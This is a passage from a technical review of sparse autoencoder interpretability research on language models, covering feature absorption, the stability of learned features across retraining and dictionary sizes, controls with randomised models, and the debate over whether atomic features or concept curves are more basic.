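After absorption, going by the counts, the two concepts seem to exclude each other, although one contains the other. The exclusion is hard to establish, because two unrelated features that fire on 80 and 20 of 10,000 tokens have about an 85 per cent chance of never firing together. The decoder directions have also moved closer together, since the "short" feature now has to add the first-letter information too. Absorption therefore works against the link between co-activation and direction that Li and colleagues found in Gemma. The effect would mostly not show up in their counts, though, because they counted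 co-activation within blocks of 256 tokens, and the s-feature would probably fire on some other word in the same block.

Training favours absorption for the same reason it favoured a single "dog" feature over separate "animal" and "dog" parts. In this example, absorption reduces the number of firings from 120 to 100. If each part has strength 1, the merged feature fires with strength √2, so the sum of strengths falls from 120 to about 108. Jin and colleagues prove that even partial absorption lowers a penalty on the sum of strengths, and that the penalty falls further as the specific feature takes over more of the general feature's work. A TopK dictionary gains only when the general feature stops firing completely, because that frees a place among the k active features.

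The proof compares dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well. A merged direction can match the reconstruction from separate directions only if the general and specific parts always occur in the same proportion. If the first-letter part is sometimes stronger relative to the rest of the word, a single direction leaves an error, which a dictionary with spare features can remove by keeping the parts separate. Whether absorption is inevitable therefore depends partly on how much the proportions vary in real activations.

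### Remedies and their effect on angles

Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption by requiring a small core of features to work alone. OrtSAE penalises high cosine similarities between decoder directions. C²R, from Jin and colleagues, instead penalises similar features through their activity over a batch of tokens. It pairs each feature with the one whose direction is most similar. For each feature in the pair, it squares the activation strengths, sums them over the batch and takes the square root. It then adds the two results and multiplies the total by the square of the cosine between the two directions, so perpendicular features incur no penalty.

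Before weighting, the total for the two features in the example is √100 + √20, or about 14.5, without absorption and √80 + √40, or about 15.3, with it. The total is therefore lower without absorption, whereas the ordinary penalty is lower with it. The theoretical guarantee requires the general feature's activity on its own tokens to be large enough compared with the specific remainder. In dictionaries with 65,536 features, this condition held for 88.1 per cent of 4,555 absorption pairs. According to Jin and colleagues, Matryoshka addresses both splitting and absorption but makes reconstruction somewhat worse, while OrtSAE addresses only absorption.

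OrtSAE and C²R both add a penalty that discourages features from having similar directions. If a dictionary trained with either method has few clusters, the penalty may be the cause, so the angles between its decoder directions are poor evidence about the angles between the model's own feature directions.

### Different random starts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the output of one layer's neurons in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. To compare two dictionaries, they matched the features one-to-one so that the average cosine was as high as possible, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same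 partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

Two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features by this standard. Dictionaries of 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Adding more runs slowly reduced the share of features found in only one dictionary. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others.

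Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fires. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fired on fragments of longer words. A single dictionary can therefore miss concepts that another run would find, so a concept's absence from a feature map does not show that the model lacks it.

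Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the dictionaries in its public Gemma 2 collection started from the same random seed. Similarities between these dictionaries may therefore partly reflect their common starting point. Li and colleagues compared layers in the collection, but only through overall statistics such as the spectrum.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of individual features. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but about half the features reappeared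 in at least 95 per cent and about a tenth in no more than 5 per cent. The study did not require the encoder directions to match, which is one likely reason its figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose.

The unstable features mattered less to the model. Removing them from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower firing rates. Many responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic explanations, compared with 11 per cent for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent, compared with 32 per cent.

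Stability also depended on the type of dictionary. In the table, stable features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable ones in at most 5 per cent.

| Dictionary | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
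| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

Allowing more active features made the TopK dictionaries less stable, as Paulo and Belrose had also found. But allowing fewer to gain stability can conflict with the advice of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found that too few active features cause a dictionary to mix concepts that occur together. A stable feature can still be wrong, since every run may mix the same concepts if doing so reduces the training loss.

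### Unstable features in stable subspaces

An unstable feature may be noise, or it may be one of many possible ways to describe a region that every dictionary recovers. Gerasimov and colleagues took the space spanned by all the unstable features of one run and found that its leading directions accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for those of the original run. The unstable features therefore occupied largely the same space in each run, even though their individual directions changed.

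They reproduced this in a small artificial dictionary with 32 dimensions. Eighty of its directions were spread through the whole space, and another 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained on sums of eight of these directions recovered the 80 in nearly every run. They recovered the 20 in the plane only about a quarter of the time, although they agreed on the plane itself well above chance. With so many directions in two dimensions, several combinations can give the same sum, so the data only partly determine which features a dictionary learns.

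Similarly, if a dictionary covers a circle with many features, retraining could preserve the circle while moving the features along it. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features spanned far more than a plane. Their effective number of dimensions was about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for equally large samples of stable features. The unstable features could include pieces of many different curves, but the measurement does not show that they do.

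In other models, the same researchers found that either a majority or a large minority of features were stable. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which Li and colleagues studied with a dictionary of about the same size, 56 per cent of features were stable and only 1.3 per cent were unstable. Most points on a map of such a dictionary should reappear after retraining with the same settings, though not necessarily in the same places.

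### More training data

More training does not remove all the instability. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent when Gerasimov and colleagues increased training to 10 billion tokens. Adding data makes a larger difference when the dictionary has been trained on much less. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used the matching test of Paulo and Belrose to compare dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. The middle column gives the share of features whose encoder and decoder directions matched the same partner, and the last column also requires both cosines to be above 0.7.

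| Dictionary and training tokens | Same partner | Shared with the 500-million-token dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK, 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK, 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU, 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU, 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU, 50 million | 85% | 47% |

Dictionaries trained on 25 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million, so reconstruction becomes good long before the features stabilize. Absorption did not fall consistently with more data, which fits the explanation that the training objective causes it.

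The figures may overstate how much independent runs would share. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched features, and in two of them both features have the same index number in their dictionaries. With thousands of features in each dictionary, this would be very unlikely unless the dictionaries had started from the same weights. A match is also weak evidence on its own that two features respond to the same thing. In one example pair, the feature from the small-data dictionary fired on the word "average", while its match fired on mathematical formatting.

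### Dictionaries for untrained models

Retraining a dictionary shows which patterns depend on the dictionary, but a pattern that survives may still come from the text rather than the language model. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters by replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they replaced all the weights, and in another they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the model's first layer.

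For each dictionary, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features and had another language model write an explanation of each from examples of where it fired. They then tested how well the explanation distinguished tokens on which the feature fired from tokens on which it did not. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer. Dictionaries for trained and randomised models often explained a similar share of the variance too. As a check, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, which pushed the explanation scores close to chance.

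The trained and randomised models did differ in how many different tokens their features responded to. Features in trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while those in randomised models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer. A feature for the token "Wednesday" is easy to explain, so it scores well on interpretability even if the model has learned nothing about Wednesdays.

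Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability also distinguishes trained from untrained models. When they trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features reappeared across runs, although many features still had high explanation scores. Reappearing in nearly every run is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects learned structure than having a high explanation score.

The same caution applies to the labels on a feature map. A random model might produce a clump of features for Arabic letters because the tokens differ from those of other scripts. A simple argument by Heap and colleagues makes this more plausible. If the input to a layer is a sum of concept directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

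Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the strengths z unchanged. In this linear case, a dictionary that recovered the same concepts before and after the multiplication would find exactly the same co-activation. Co-activation groups that come from the text could therefore persist through random layers. Real layers are not linear, although the researchers found similar behaviour in small random networks with ReLUs.

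No published study appears to have run this control on clusters or circles of SAE features. The closest tests concern other objects:

- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw dimensions of three randomly initialised models. Its unsupervised search found none in two of them and one incoherent feature in the third.
- *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) includes an untrained model among its controls for the paths that raw activations take through the layers.
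- *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) built geometric complexes from the neurons of small networks, and those from untrained networks were not consistently smaller than those from trained ones.

If a randomised model keeps its trained embeddings, a calendar circle could survive because the embeddings already contain one. If the embeddings are random too, the month tokens start in no order, but attention would still mix in the surrounding words. Averaged over ordinary text, "December" and "January" might then end up close together because they occur near similar words. Using prompts that differ only in the month would remove this source of order.

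*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary dictionaries with ones whose encoder or decoder stays fixed at random values. The fixed versions were only modestly worse at preserving the model's predictions. In detecting known concepts with five features at a time, the gap was 3 to 8 per cent. A map of random decoder directions has no meaningful neighbourhoods, so good scores on these tests do not imply that a dictionary's geometry is informative.

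### The case for atomic features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the model's true features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that dictionaries can differ this much and still recover parts of one underlying list. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K "atomic" directions with positive strengths, from a much larger set of M. They also assume that no combination of up to 2K atomic directions nearly cancels out, so the strengths can be recovered from the sum.

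If every combination of K atoms occurs, with enough variety in their strengths, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features for some activations. The researchers compare this to vocabulary. Someone who usually sees trees next to pavements could invent one word for the pair, but would then need that word and another meaning "without the pavement" to describe a tree in a field.

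Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom and reconstruct activations only approximately. For them, the researchers prove what they call the recovery principle. Rank the atoms by pᵢ, the probability that atom i is present. A dictionary with m features recovers every atom that satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …)

where C is a constant and the sum covers all the atoms that are too rare to be among the top m. The most common atoms come first, and larger dictionaries recover more of them. The result requires that the dictionary use the right number of active features and come close to the best possible loss. Each atom must also sometimes occur without any given other atom, because no method could separate two that always appear together.

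The guarantee is weak in practice. If frequencies fall as 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows with the square root of m. Ignoring the constant, it would cover 64 atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 features and about 360 in one of 131,072. The experiments therefore test a much stronger form of stability than the theorem guarantees.

### Stability across sizes and datasets

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. The results may not carry over to most of the dictionaries discussed so far, which describe activations for single tokens inside a model that predicts the next token.

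The researchers trained TopK dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million texts. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73 per cent of the features for the Google model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in every larger dictionary, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. When the researchers matched features by the correlation of their strengths instead, the figures were 60 and 66 per cent.

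This is consistent with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between large dictionaries. The roughly 3,000 matched features are just over 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. A stable core of common features can exist alongside a much larger set that changes from run to run. As the theory predicts, the more common features in the small dictionaries were more likely to persist.

Changing the training texts had a larger effect. Dictionaries of 16,384 features, trained on five different selections of the data, shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. One comparison was between datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets that were not. Principal components from the same selections mostly had no matches, and no comparison matched more than 15 per cent of them. PCA is a fairly easy baseline to beat, since small changes in the data can rotate components with similar variances.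 Still, the result shows that dictionaries preserve more than the overall shape of the cloud.

### Parent features that vanish and return

The theory also predicts that a general feature can split into specific ones and then return as the dictionary grows. Suppose a model represents cats as "pet" plus "cat" and dogs as "pet" plus "dog", with three perpendicular directions of equal strength. A dictionary with one feature available for pets would use a mixture of all three directions. With two, it would use "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no feature would fire on both animals. With three, it could use the original directions, and the general "pet" feature would return. Peng and colleagues call the mixtures "molecules".

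This sequence appeared for words starting with "a". The table shows how often the best feature for that letter fired on words with four beginnings.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features had replaced the general "a" feature for most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". Their directions still contained a component for "a", so the information remained even though the feature that marked it had disappeared. The general feature remained when the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest one. Much of the splitting may therefore come from having too few active features, rather than from dictionary size alone.

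In the pet example, the "pet and cat" and "pet and dog" features have a cosine of 0.5 because they share the "pet" direction, while the "cat" and "dog" features in the larger dictionary are perpendicular. The researchers use this to explain why the similarity between their prefix features nearly disappeared in the largest dictionary. They suggest that the Golden Gate Bridge neighbourhood in Claude 3 Sonnet has the same cause, with its features sharing a San Francisco component that Anthropic's dictionaries couldn't separate because they allowed too few active features. If so, the features in that neighbourhood would be much less similar in a dictionary with more active features. The places would still be related, but the relation would appear as a shared feature instead of a small angle.

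For nested concepts, the theory predicts firing patterns more firmly than directions. If a child feature with strength zⱼ fires only when its parent does, then for any positive number λ

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

Both dictionaries describe the same activation, and the two features fire on the same inputs in each, but the angle between the features differs. A dictionary with perpendicular parent and child features could therefore represent a hierarchy just as well as one in which they overlap.

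### Whether features or curves come first

Peng and colleagues argue that features firing together can produce a curve even if their directions have no special arrangement, so circles and curves need not conflict with a theory of one-dimensional atoms. They gave the Google model all 366 dates, such as "February 29", and recorded how strongly twelve month-related features from the largest dictionary fired. PCA on those twelve numbers, without the decoder directions, gave a curve like the one from the raw embeddings. The same analysis of eight colour features gave a similar result for 374 colours written as hexadecimal codes. The colour features also fired on text in several languages and on paintings, so they are not specific to the codes.

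*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* takes the opposite view and treats the curve as basic. On this account, the features are pieces of the curve, and the boundaries between them depend largely on the dictionary.

The date and colour experiments fit both views, because features that tile a curve would give the same result. If each feature fires most strongly at one point on a circle and more weakly on either side, nearby points have similar lists of feature strengths, and PCA on those lists recovers the circle. The researchers also chose the twelve and eight features by inspection. The views differ more clearly on other questions.

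| | If features are basic | If the curve is basic |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the features on a curve | Linearly independent, so twelve month features span twelve dimensions | Confined to the few dimensions of the curve |
| A new random start | The same features return | The curve returns, but the cuts between features can move |
| A larger dictionary | The number of features on the curve stops growing | The pieces can become narrower |
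| Positions between features | Mixtures of the features on either side | Intermediate values of the concept |

The entry on directions follows from the assumption that combinations of a few atoms never nearly cancel. Any three directions in a plane have a combination that cancels exactly, so under that assumption a plane can hold at most two atoms. The month circle would then be only the most visible part of a representation with more dimensions.

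The weekdays fit the feature view fairly well. In a large sample of web text, Gupta and colleagues found activations in seven clusters, with the space between them largely empty. Even sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days did not fill that space. But if the weekday features were pieces of a curve, the seven fixed clusters would also keep those pieces in place when the dictionary is retrained, so stable weekday features would not show which view is right. Quantities with many values, such as hue or the number of characters in a line, provide a harder test.

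Published dictionaries show some crowding of directions. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar decoder directions in dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and counted the principal components needed to explain 80 per cent of each group's variance. Groups of more than three features had a median of 2.18 features per component in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral. Equally similar directions with no further structure would give between 1.25 and 1.5, so the excess is clear for GPT-2 and small for Mistral.

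The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives mixed evidence on whether features are arbitrary divisions of a curve. Attention heads shift the whole curve at once, which favours treating it as a unit. But the range of counts each feature covers hardly changed with dictionary size, whereas arbitrary divisions could have moved.
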